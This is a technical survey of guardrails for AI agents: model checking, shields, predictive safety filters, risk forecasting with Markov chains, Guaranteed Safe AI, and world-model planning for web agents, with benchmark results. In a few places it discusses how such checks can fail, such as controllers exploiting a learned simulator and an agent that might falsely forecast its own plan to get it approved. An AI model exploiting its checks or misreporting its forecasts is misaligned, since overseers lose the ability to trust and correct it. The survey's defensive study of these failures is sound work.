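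Trials cover only the situations someone sets up. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore rebuilt the two-person dilemma on a five-by-five grid and used a model checker, a program that examines every possible course of events. They proved that a person in danger would never fall if the robot had a safe path to them, but they could not prove that nobody would fall, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. The proof holds for the grid, which replaced the physical arena because the checker needed a finite number of states.

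### Shields that rule out unsafe actions in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a similar exhaustive method to control what a learning agent may do. The method starts with a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment with a finite number of states. The requirement is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, it might require an open valve to stay open for at least three seconds.

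A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment tries to cause a violation and the agent tries to prevent one. It removes the states that violate the requirement, then repeatedly removes any state from which the environment can force the agent into one already removed. When no more states can be removed this way, those that remain form the safe set, from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in this set. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, or wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

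Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Suppose the car moves in whole squares and can change its speed by one square per step, just before it moves. At three squares per step, it needs three squares to stop, because it moves two squares, then one, then none. If it keeps that speed with five squares left, it will have only two left after the next step, which is too few to stop. The shield therefore permits only braking when five squares remain.

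The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real environment might do that affects the requirement, though the model can be coarse and can include events that never happen. If the road is icy and the brakes act one step late, the car needs six squares to stop and goes over the edge even if it brakes at once. A shield whose model includes ice would make the car brake earlier, but would also slow it on dry roads.

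Writing the model used to require an expert. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from a simulated grid world with a single command, then computes the shield once, before training begins. In one test world, an agent has to cross a slippery floor without touching lava, and in another it has to escape an opponent. The model can match the grid world exactly because the grid world is itself a program with known rules. Nobody can generate a complete model of a real road or a user's computer in this way.

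### Safety filters that keep a way out

For machines with many continuous quantities, such as positions and speeds, it can be impractical to compute the whole safe set in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, instead search for a single safe way out at each step. Their predictive safety filter receives the action u that a learning program proposes and looks for a plan of N actions, u₀ to u_(N−1), that solves this problem:

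minimise ‖u − u₀‖

subject to x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i), with every state x_i and action u_i within its limits, and x_N in the terminal safe set

Here f is the model of the machine, and the terminal safe set contains states from which a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For a car, this set could be all states in which it is stopped on the road. The filter carries out only u₀ and keeps the rest of the plan as a backup. If the proposed action u can begin a safe plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to u that allows a safe plan.

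Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s with 60 m of road left, and it can slow down by 5 m/s each second. A learning program proposes to accelerate by 2 m/s over the next second. The car would cover 21 m in that second and need another 48.4 m to stop, which is too far. If it keeps its speed, it covers 20 m and then needs 40 m, so it stops exactly at the end of the road. The filter therefore changes the acceleration from 2 m/s² to 0. The car does not need to brake yet, but the backup plan is to brake fully once that second ends.

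One second later, the filter searches for a new plan. If it finds none, it follows the rest of the old plan, then switches to the controller for the terminal safe set. The machine therefore stays safe even when the search fails, as long as the old plan was correct.

In the simplest version, the proof requires f to be exact everywhere along the planned path. If the car's brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes, it stops after 44.4 m, which is 4.4 m past the end of the road. Wabersich and Zeilinger also give a version for uncertain models, in which a tube around the predicted path contains the true path with a chosen probability. The whole tube must stay within the limits, so the car would have to brake earlier. This version doesn't need an exact model, but it assumes that engineers have estimated the uncertainty correctly.

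Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem, which always has a solution, to steer the machine back towards states from which a safe plan exists. They demonstrate the method in numerical examples. It can help only while recovery is still possible, as when a car has drifted out of its lane.

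### Estimating the risk of a language-model agent

*ProbGuard* (2025), first released as Pro2Guard, applies this kind of forecasting to agents controlled by language models. It sorts situations into a few abstract states and models the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another. It uses the chain to estimate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state, so that it can intervene beforehand.

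For example, suppose a household agent can be in three states: stove off, stove on and unattended, or fire. Earlier runs give these probabilities for the next step:

| Current state | Stove off | Stove on, unattended | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove off | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stove on, unattended | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fire | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let p_k be the probability of a fire within k steps. It follows from the probabilities for one step fewer:

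p_k(off) = 0.9 p_(k−1)(off) + 0.1 p_(k−1)(on)

p_k(on) = 0.7 p_(k−1)(off) + 0.2 p_(k−1)(on) + 0.1

The risk of fire starts at 0 whether the stove is off or on. With the stove off, it is 0 within one step, 0.01 within two and 0.021 within three, compared with 0.1, 0.12 and 0.131 with the stove on. A guardrail that intervenes when the risk within three steps exceeds 10% therefore lets the agent work while the stove is off and steps in when the agent leaves it on, before there is a fire.

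The horizon matters as much as the threshold. Within 11 steps, the risk is 10.6% even when the stove is off, so the same threshold would stop an agent that had done nothing dangerous. Blum and colleagues also found that a robot that simulates far enough ahead predicts danger from every action and stops moving. They simulated only 7.5 to 15 seconds ahead, and shortened the forecast for any action that led to danger.

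A Markov chain also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. If a stove becomes more dangerous the longer it stays on, a single "on" state can't represent the increasing risk. Rare events are also hard to estimate. If the records contain 50 visits to a state and no fires, the simplest estimate of the risk is zero, but the true risk could be almost 6% per visit and still produce such a record one time in twenty. The probabilities depend on the agent as well as its environment, so if a new language model left the stove on more often, the old chain would underestimate the risk.

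*ProbGuard* reports that its system can improve safety while preserving task performance in experiments with embodied agents and autonomous driving. In these settings, people can often list the unsafe states in advance, such as a collision. But an agent on an ordinary computer can cause harms that nobody has listed, and a Markov chain cannot estimate the probability of a state it does not contain.

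### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. In its approach, a world model describes how the AI system affects its environment, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the car example, f is the world model, the end of the road gives the specification, and the search for a plan acts as the verifier.

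The main objection is that proofs depend on an accurate world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, and holds for the physical world only as far as those symbols describe it correctly. Proving that an AI system will not help to cause a pandemic, for instance, would require a precise model of human biology and detailed data about the present state of the world, neither of which exists.

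Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial reply. In their framework, the world model does not have to be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system operates. Where something is uncertain, the model can allow for more possibilities than really exist. For example, an engineer who does not know how strong a car's brakes are can assume the weakest plausible value and still obtain a valid guarantee.

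This reply works well for brakes, because a car can still drive when the model assumes the weakest plausible braking, but it works badly when almost any action could plausibly lead to disaster. If a model has to allow for every way a published text might influence its readers, the verifier can approve hardly any text. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against guarantees about society or biology, but much weaker against guarantees about a machine with a limited task.

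Agents might also learn the models instead of having researchers write them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn a predictive model together with a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work that measures the error such a simplification introduces. The paper sets out a research programme, so it does not yet answer Dickson.

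### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, has suggested a guardrail that does not need a complete formal model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that explains data and answers questions but has no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm.

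The predictor should consider several theories of how the world works, weighting each by its probability. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and an action's chance of causing harm under them is 0.1%, 2% and 50%, respectively. The overall risk is then 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.005, or about 0.8%. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the least likely theory. A predictor that used only the most likely theory would put the risk at 0.1% and approve the action under a threshold of 0.5%.

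Someone could turn such a predictor into an agent by adding a short program that uses it for model-based planning, much as Vanderelst and Winfield made their robot harmful by changing one line. But a system without goals has no reason to give a false forecast to get an action approved, whereas an agent judging its own plan might. This advantage depends on whether training produces a predictor without hidden goals. A lack of goals also does not make the forecasts accurate, and in the example the decision depends on whether the predictor gives the third theory a probability of 1% or 0.1%.

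### From laboratory robots to open software

Conditions in the robot trials were very favourable to prediction. The experimenters programmed both the simulator and the robots that stood in for people, so those robots behaved much as the simulator predicted. The cameras gave nearly exact positions, the robot had only a few dozen actions to choose from, and a wrong prediction could be corrected half a second later. The success rates therefore do not indicate how often a language model would correctly predict the effects of a command on a user's computer.

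The robot switched between two rescues even though its simulator was good, and two robots with the same simulation engine predicted each other's behaviour wrongly. A better world model would not by itself fix either fault in a software agent that keeps revising its plan or shares a system with other agents. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, similarly concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, evaluation and execution.

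A guarantee for software is most plausible where people wrote the relevant rules. An operating system uses fixed rules to decide which folders a program may change. If the system enforces those rules correctly, engineers can hope to prove that an agent will never write outside its project folder. No comparable rules determine whether every program on a machine will still work next week.

The safety filter also suggests a way to manage without such a prediction. Its terminal safe set can include states other than a standstill. In software, a state that the agent can restore is a better choice, because stopping halfway through a database update may do more harm than finishing it. Restoring a tested snapshot of the computer could therefore be the backup plan for the Python change, as long as the change has no effects outside the machine. Restoring a snapshot does not recall a sent email, so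 the decision to send one still depends on a forecast or a person's approval.

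## Experiments on agents that plan in simulation

Winfield's robots used a hand-written simulator. Nobody can write one for every website, so a web agent that plans ahead needs a learned simulator. Reinforcement learning researchers have built such world models since the early 1990s, mostly for games, and since 2023 others have used language models the same way. Their experiments test whether an agent completes more tasks when it plans with predictions, but rarely record whether the predictions would have revealed a harm.

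### World models in reinforcement learning

Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) is an early example of an agent that plans in simulation. After each real step, a Dyna agent improves its policy and updates a model of what its actions lead to. It then simulates extra steps with the model and learns from them as if they had happened. An agent that practises ten simulated steps for every real one can often reach the same skill with fewer real steps than an agent that doesn't simulate.

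In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber built agents that learned to play games from images. One neural network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, a second predicted the next list, and a small controller learned to act. For a shooting game, they trained the controller entirely inside the model and then moved it to the real game. Some controllers found movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing, but did badly in the real game. This was an early case of model exploitation. Adding randomness to the predictions made the model harder to exploit.

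MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues published in 2020, also uses its model while it plays. Before each move, it searches through possible sequences of moves. It predicts only the reward, the value of each position and which moves look promising, not the board or the screen. This works well for winning games but would be a weakness in a safety check, because the model may leave out any change that never affects the reward.

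DreamerV3, from Hafner and colleagues (2023), learns its policy from rollouts in a compressed internal state. During play, the policy picks each action directly, without comparing possible futures. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents its successor, Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings and practised only inside its world model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself, and it outperformed an earlier offline agent from OpenAI while using a hundredth of the data.

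| System | What the model predicts | When the agent looks ahead with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna (1991) | Next state and reward | In training |
| Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) | Next compressed image and, in the shooting game, whether the player dies | In training, for the shooting game |
| MuZero (2020) | Reward, value of the position, promising moves | While acting, and in training |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Next internal state, reward, whether the game continues | In training |

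An agent that practises inside a model makes its early mistakes there instead of in the real environment. But an agent that looks ahead only during training does not check a particular action before taking it, so MuZero is the only one of these four systems that resembles an agent that simulates a command before running it.

### Planning in words

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao et al., 2023) describes RAP, a method that uses a language model's general knowledge instead of a network trained on one game. The same language model proposes actions and predicts their results. One test was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time into a given arrangement.

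Suppose a blue block sits on a red one and the goal is to put the red block on the blue one. Given this description, the model proposes a few actions, such as lifting the blue block. For each action, it describes the state that would follow. After the blue block is lifted, for example, the hand holds it and nothing covers the red one. The program scores each step partly by the probability the model assigns to the action and partly by how much of the goal the predicted state meets. It then repeats the process from the predicted states, producing a tree of possible plans.

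The tree soon has too many branches to explore fully, so RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide where to look next. From a state s, it follows the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of how good the action is, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts tries of the action there, and w sets the weight on exploration. With w = 1 and ten visits to the state, an action with an estimate of 0.6 after eight tries gets 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14, while one with an estimate of 0.4 after two tries gets 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47. The search tries the second action next because its estimate rests on fewer tries.

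Hao and colleagues reported that a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters using RAP did better at generating plans in Blocksworld than GPT-4 reasoning step by step, a relative improvement of 33%. But Blocksworld suits the method unusually well. Unlike a shopping site, it has a state that a few sentences can fully describe, rules that never change, and dynamics simple enough for a programmer to simulate exactly in a few lines of code.

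Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, applied the idea to websites. They reasoned that a language model trained on much of the web should know roughly what happens when someone clicks "Add to cart". Their agent, WebDreamer, repeats five steps:

1. A language model receives the user's task and a screenshot of the page, and samples several possible actions.
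2. It reviews the list and removes actions that are clearly irrelevant.
3. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change.
4. It rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program collects several predictions and ratings for each action and averages them.
5. The program carries out the action with the highest average, takes a new screenshot and starts again.

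In one illustration, the agent is looking for a computer disk and considers clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into the search box. It chooses "Electronics", which has the highest score, 0.8. Five ratings of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 would average 0.8.

To test whether the predictions mattered, Gu and colleagues removed step 3 and had the model rate the actions directly. This version did only slightly better than an agent that did not compare candidates, and clearly worse than the full method. Writing out an action's consequences therefore seems to help a language model judge it, although some of the benefit may come from generating more text before deciding.

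The program can also run longer rollouts, in which the model proposes the next action on each predicted page. In a test on real websites, WebDreamer still beat the agent without simulation when it looked two or three steps ahead, but by less than with one step. The model tended to propose clicks that seemed helpful but were on things the predicted page did not contain, so every path began to look successful and the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones. Gu and colleagues therefore simulated only one step in their main experiments.

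The WebDreamer researchers also trained a smaller world model, Dreamer-7B, because OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they had been using, was slow and expensive. To create 3.1 million training examples, a program clicked and typed its way through web pages more or less at random, and another model described what had changed between the screenshots taken before and after each action. With Dreamer-7B as its simulator, WebDreamer's success rate on one benchmark was 21.9%, up from 17.2% with the same model before this training. Training on another 25,000 examples from each of the benchmark's three websites raised the rate to 23.2%. An agent using this simulator can choose an action without first trying the alternatives, but only because another program has already tried millions of actions.

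### Predicting changes instead of pages

WebDreamer predicts only what changes on the page. Chae and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do the same for their agent, WMA. Li and colleagues explain in their survey that a web page can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, while a typical action alters only a handful of elements. Most of the output of a model trained to reproduce the whole page is therefore copied text. To avoid this, Chae and colleagues turned each pair of before-and-after pages into a short description of the difference, such as "the cart now holds three items", and trained the model to predict that description.

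Short descriptions are easier to produce and compare, but according to Li and colleagues, this format lost accuracy fastest in WebDreamer's tests as the horizon grew. A more serious problem for safety is that readers assume anything the description omits is unchanged. If clicking a button adds an item to the cart and also signs the user up for a newsletter, a forecast that mentions only the cart looks correct and complete.

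*SimuRA* (Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents the same cycle of proposing, simulating and judging as a general design for agents, with a world model that describes states in ordinary language. Its agent had a 32.2% success rate on flight searches, compared with 0% for an existing browsing agent, but the two agents differed in more than their planning. In a fairer comparison, against a version of SimuRA that planned without a simulator, simulation raised task completion by up to 124%.

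### Simulated search compared with search on the live site

An agent can also learn what a click does by trying it. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), a web agent tries several paths through a site before choosing one. The search keeps a list of the pages it has reached, each with a priority score. It opens the page with the highest score, and a language model rates from the screenshots whether the task is complete, on track or failed. If the page is not rated highly enough, the agent proposes up to five actions, carries out each one and adds the resulting pages to the list. The search goes at most five actions deep and examines at most 20 pages before the agent commits to the best path it has found.

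To get from one branch to another, the program has to return to an earlier page. The browser's back button may lose the agent's position on the page or text it has typed, so the program resets the whole website and repeats the actions that led to the earlier page.

This works on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on working imitations of a classified-ads site, a shop and a forum, because the experimenters run the sites and can reset them. An agent cannot reset a real shop. If it clicks "Place order" to see what happens and finds that it has bought the wrong cable, the order stands. Replaying actions is also risky, because if the path to a page includes sending a message to a seller, the agent sends it again each time the search returns to that page. Live search therefore needs either an isolated copy of the site or actions that can be undone.

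Gu and colleagues tested both methods and a reactive agent that used neither on 233 human-checked VisualWebArena tasks. All three used GPT-4o. The ranges show the averages for the three websites.

| | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Live tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Real actions per task | 3.4–5.1 | 4.1–5.2 | 9.9–13.6 |
| Seconds per task | 68–88 | 179–234 | 749–972 |

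WebDreamer took only slightly more real actions than the reactive agent and finished in about a quarter of the time that live search needed. Live search solved six or seven more of the 233 tasks than WebDreamer. (The count varies by one because Gu and colleagues give WebDreamer's score as 23.2% in another table.) If the runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about four percentage points, so the experiment does not show which method completes more tasks. The differences in time and real actions are far too large to be due to chance.

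The gain over the reactive agent is also uncertain on this benchmark alone, but WebDreamer did better on two sets of tasks on real websites too. It completed 37% of tasks against the reactive agent's 26% on one set, and 25% against 20% on the other. Across the benchmark and both sets, WebDreamer completed about 117 of 437 tasks and the reactive agent 88. On the same assumption, that difference of nearly seven percentage points is more than twice its standard error. Live search has no score on the real websites because nobody could reset them.

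Koh and colleagues' own experiments help explain why even live search failed at most tasks, although it never had to predict a page. They varied how the program rated pages on a set of 200 tasks:

| How the search rated pages | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| One GPT-4o rating | 28.5% |
| Average of 20 GPT-4o ratings | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own answer | 43.5% |

In all three lower rows, the search used the real result of every action. Increasing the number of ratings from one to 20 added 8.5 points, twice as much as searching with a single rating had added. Noisy ratings make a search pick pages that only look good, as the optimizer's curse would suggest. Even with the benchmark's own answer, the agent failed at more than half the tasks, because it often did not propose the right actions within the limits of the search. A better world model can improve only the predictions,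 not the proposals or the ratings. Qian and colleagues likewise found that agents often gained little from access to an exact simulator.

To handle irreversible actions, Koh and colleagues suggested a classifier that stops the search before a destructive step, fixed rules where people know which pages are off limits, or a world model. These approaches combine well, since an agent could try reversible clicks on the real site and simulate only steps such as placing an order or sending a message.

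### How far these results still apply

Both teams published in 2024 and used GPT-4o, which was released in May of that year. Other methods had already overtaken live search on WebArena, a similar but older benchmark without the visual tasks. Koh and colleagues' agent reached 19.2% there with search, while AgentOccam reached 43.1%. AgentOccam's developers had mainly improved how it reads pages and which actions it can take. In January 2025, OpenAI reported 58.1% for its Computer-Using Agent, a model trained to operate a screen directly. The success rates in the tables above are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do. The comparison between methods may stay valid for longer, but only if simulation still helps when the underlying model is stronger.

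Shen, Hu and colleagues, in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, give mixed evidence on whether simulation helps web agents. In February 2026 they reran WebDreamer on the same 233 tasks with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-Plus. It completed 22.7% of them, the same share as a reactive agent using that model. On 300 tasks on real websites, WebDreamer completed 14.7% and the reactive agent 12.7%. With another model, GLM-4.5v, simulation raised success on the classified-ads site from 21.4% to 33.9%. The benefit of simulation ranged from zero to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the tasks. None of these tests used one of the strongest models of 2026.

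Shen and colleagues also tried to fix a weakness in WebDreamer, which always picks the best of its candidates even if all of them are bad. In their agent, WAC, a judge model rates the predicted result of each action. If no rating reaches a threshold, the agent receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions, repeating this for up to a set number of rounds. The agent can also get advice from the world model before it proposes actions.

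WAC completed 24.5% of the 233 tasks, four more tasks than the other two agents, which each completed 22.7%. On the 56 classified-ads tasks, revising the actions added one success to WebDreamer's 18, and the advice added one more. These differences are too small to show that revision or the advice helps. A version that revised a single proposed action did as well as one that started from several, which suggests that revising one action may replace sampling many, with less computation.

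The paper describes its method as risk-aware, but the judge rates whether an action will fail, partly complete or fully complete the task. An action that completes the task but also exposes the user's address would get the highest rating. If every round ends below the threshold, WAC carries out the highest-rated action anyway, so it can't refuse to act, which a guardrail must be able to do.

### When only one attempt is allowed

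*World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Domingues et al., 2025) studied tools that an agent cannot try repeatedly. Nobody would make ten payments in the hope that one is right, whereas someone can check ten versions of a mathematical proof and keep the correct one.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write a function call, a structured command to a tool, for a user's request. They also trained it to predict what the tool would return after a given call, first from logs of earlier runs and later through live practice. For each request, the model writes k candidate calls and estimates the probability that each will pass. The program sends the tool only the call most likely to pass by the model's estimate.

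On a benchmark of single requests, the average score across all tasks rose from 84.3% with one candidate to 88.2% with eight, but only to 88.4% with 64. With a perfect predictor, extra candidates would have kept raising the score as long as they included new correct calls, so the plateau suggests that the predictor's errors, or a lack of new correct candidates, limited further gains.

The model can also send no call when it predicts that every candidate will fail, which makes the calls it does send more reliable. WAC lacks this option. But the model was trained in an environment where failed calls had no real consequences, and the benchmark's test set came from the same collection of requests as the training data. To use the method for payments, a company would first need a test version of its payment system or a long record of past mistakes.

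The "next state" in these experiments is also very simple. The model in effect predicts whether the benchmark's checker will accept the call or report an error. For a payment, the checker could require the right function, account number and amount. The prediction does not cover whether the account will then have too little money for the rent, although that is part of the state after the payment.

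### Fewer irreversible actions

*DreamPhase*, by Hamidi, Ye and Plataniotis, comes closer to measuring harm because it counts irreversible actions as well as successes. Its agent runs multi-step rollouts in a compressed internal state, as Dreamer does. It scores the branches, allowing for uncertainty, removes some with a safety gate, and turns the best into a short written note that the language model reads before it acts. The language model needs no retraining.

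On WebShop, a simulated online shop, DreamPhase made fewer than ten calls to the environment per episode, compared with about 40 for an earlier search method. Irreversible actions fell by a factor of about five on WebShop and 4.9 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

Much of this reduction may come from making fewer calls rather than from foresight. If a fixed share of all calls were irreversible, making a quarter as many calls would by itself cut irreversible actions to a quarter. Only the further drop from a quarter to a fifth would then be due to the predictions and the safety gate. A comparison with an agent that made equally few calls without predicting anything would separate the two effects. The distinction may not matter to a user, since fewer needless actions are safer whatever the reason, but it matters to someone deciding whether to trust the safety gate with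 a particular action.

Whether an action can be reversed also doesn't determine whether it is harmful. A shopping task is meant to end with buying the product the user asked for, even though the purchase is irreversible, and a changed privacy setting may expose data before anyone switches it back.

### One model that proposes and predicts

In the newest work, a single model does even more of the planning. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (October 2026) presents Agima, an agent whose model reasons in language, proposes actions and generates pictures of what it expects to see afterwards. After acting for several steps, Agima replaces the generated observations with real ones and plans again. Its developers first trained it on examples of how to reason about predicted futures, then rewarded it only for completing tasks. The second stage further improved its success and led it to use the predictions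 in ways nobody had demonstrated.

This design lets an agent learn when looking ahead is worthwhile. As a safety check, it has the same weakness as any veto that relies on the planner's world model. If that model wrongly represents a button as harmless, the agent may both propose pressing it and predict a harmless outcome. Rewards for completing tasks correct this error only if the harm makes the task fail.

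### Task success as evidence about harm

An agent can make good progress with poor predictions. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured progress and prediction accuracy separately, in games for which a language model had written the simulator as a program. In the maze game Montezuma's Revenge, the program predicted the player's exact position after the chosen action only 48.7% of the time, but the agent still reached five of eight goals. This was partly because the experiment returned the player to the last confirmed goal after a death or a long period without progress. Wrong predictions therefore only delayed the agent, whereas an agent that sends emails has no such checkpoint to return to.

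Dong and colleagues could restart the game from the same moment, so they also compared predicted and real positions for actions the agent considered but did not take. Ordinary task scores do not include this information. If a web agent rejects a link because it predicts an error page, nobody learns whether the error would have appeared.

Higher task success is reasonable evidence that the predictions help an agent choose actions, provided that the comparison changes nothing else. It is also some evidence about harms that stop the task, such as deleting a file that the agent needs later, but it is weak evidence about other harms.

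Success ratings usually cover only what the user asked for. Suppose an agent can order a cable in two ways, one of which also starts a monthly delivery. If the benchmark checks only that the order contains the cable, both orders count as complete. A simulator that always overlooks the monthly delivery would get the same score as one that always predicts it. The experimenters then reset the site, which removes the unwanted subscription.

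Benchmarks of this size also contain too few rare harms to measure risk recall. WebDreamer took between four and five real actions per task on 233 tasks, or roughly 1,000 in total. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, the benchmark would contain about one harmful action. Preventing it would change the success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points, much less than the variation between runs. To measure risk recall, experimenters have to collect dangerous actions deliberately, predict the result of each one and compare the prediction with the actual result.

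## Measurements of how well language models predict environments

Researchers measure a simulator's fidelity by comparing its predictions with the recorded results of actions in a real environment. This tests the predictions separately from other things that affect an agent's success, such as which actions it proposes. Since 2025, several teams have tested language models this way on text games, an online shop, command lines, phone screens and Python programs. The scores depend heavily on what counts as a match and on how much of the environment's state the model is given.

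### Scoring a prediction and a rollout

The simplest measure is next-state accuracy. The simulator receives the real history up to some point, along with the next action, and predicts the environment's response. Because the history is real, earlier mispredictions cannot affect the score. Under exact match, a prediction counts only if it is identical to the real response, so one with the same meaning in different words fails.

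For long, free-form responses, researchers often use the word-level F1 score. If p is the share of predicted words that occur in the real response, and r is the share of real words that occur in the prediction, then

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Suppose a bank's system replies "payment accepted, balance 40 euros" and the simulator predicts "payment accepted, balance 400 euros". Four of the five words in each reply match, so F1 is 0.8, even though the wrong word is the one that matters most to the user.

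One-step scores do not show whether a simulation stays usable over many steps, where errors can compound. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, therefore let agents carry out whole tasks inside the simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They define a consistency ratio:

CR = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of the same agent working directly in the real environment

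On the simulated shop WebShop, for example, an agent using GPT-4o completed 29.4% of tasks when it worked directly in the shop. It completed 16.5% when it worked in the simulator and the researchers replayed its actions in the shop, a ratio of 0.56. A ratio of 1 would not prove that the predictions were right, because the agent may have succeeded at different tasks in the two conditions. The ratio can also exceed 1 if the agent happens to find better plans in the simulator.

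### Text games and an online shop

Li and colleagues tested five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (school science experiments), TextWorld (a text adventure) and StableToolBench (the responses of many software tools). They recorded GPT-4o acting in the first four, collecting 70,000 trajectories for WebShop and 40,000 for each of the other three. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing examples. They then fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models on this data to predict the environment's next response.

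| Environment | Exact match, best prompted model | Exact match, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% | Not tested (single steps only) |

The prompted models were much larger, and each was given three examples. The best of them in each row was a 2025 version of Claude or Gemini. The ratios are averages over seven agents.

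Some of the gain from fine-tuning probably comes from learning the environment's phrasing. GPT-5's accuracy on ALFWorld rose from 35% to 67% when it saw three examples, which probably taught it little about how household objects work but did show how the game describes them. On StableToolBench, no prompted model matched a response exactly. The prompted models also got most of the words wrong, with F1 scores between 6 and 14 out of 100, compared with 79 for the fine-tuned model.

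The near-perfect scores on ALFWorld and SciWorld also depend on information that an agent would not normally have. The simulator received a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cabinets. If the description lists a mug in cabinet 3, the model can look up what opening the cabinet will reveal. Li and colleagues provided this description because the games place objects at random, so even a person could not predict where they are. Nobody can give a guardrail an equally complete description of a user's computer.

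WebShop's search results depend on a catalogue that the model has never seen in full, so the model invents products. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. This supports running harmless steps such as searches on the real site and simulating only the irreversible ones.

The two kinds of rollout failure have different consequences for safety. On WebShop, agents completed an average of 21.8% of tasks in the simulator, 20.1% on replay and 30.2% when working directly. Most simulated successes therefore seem to have been genuine, and the simulator mainly led agents to fail at tasks they could have done. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task in the simulator but only 69% on replay. This error is more dangerous in a safety check, because an agent that relied on the simulator would go ahead with a plan that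 fails.

A simulator also becomes less reliable when an agent behaves unlike the agents in the simulator's training data. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, a model trained on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o had a consistency ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on 4,000 trajectories from four other agents raised this to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four. The size of the improvement is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini succeeds at only about one task in eight, so a few tasks change the ratio a lot. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the four, the ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

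Li and colleagues also used the simulator as a check before an irreversible step. A purchase ends a WebShop task, so the agent first simulated the checkout, bought the product only if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 62%. All seven agents improved, but most gains were small for a test with at most 200 tasks. Allowing up to 50 checks lowered GPT-4-turbo's rate to 25.6%, which Li and colleagues attribute to the repeated checks making the agent's history unlike the training data. A task counted as a success if the agent bought what the user asked for, so the experiment tests only the prevention of wrong purchases, not of other harms.

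### Qwen-AgentWorld

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained language models to simulate the software that current agents use. The models cover seven domains: tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to outside services), web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, web browsing and desktop operating systems. For the last three, the models predict a text description of the screen instead of an image. The training data includes more than 10 million recorded interaction trajectories.

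Training had three stages. In the first, the model learned to continue recorded interactions. It also trained on specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity, because simulating a hospital's software, for example, requires some medical knowledge. In the second, it learned from about 7,000 examples to reason before predicting. The third used reinforcement learning on about 92,000 examples. Another language model's score made up 90% of the reward, and a program that checked correctness provided the other 10%.

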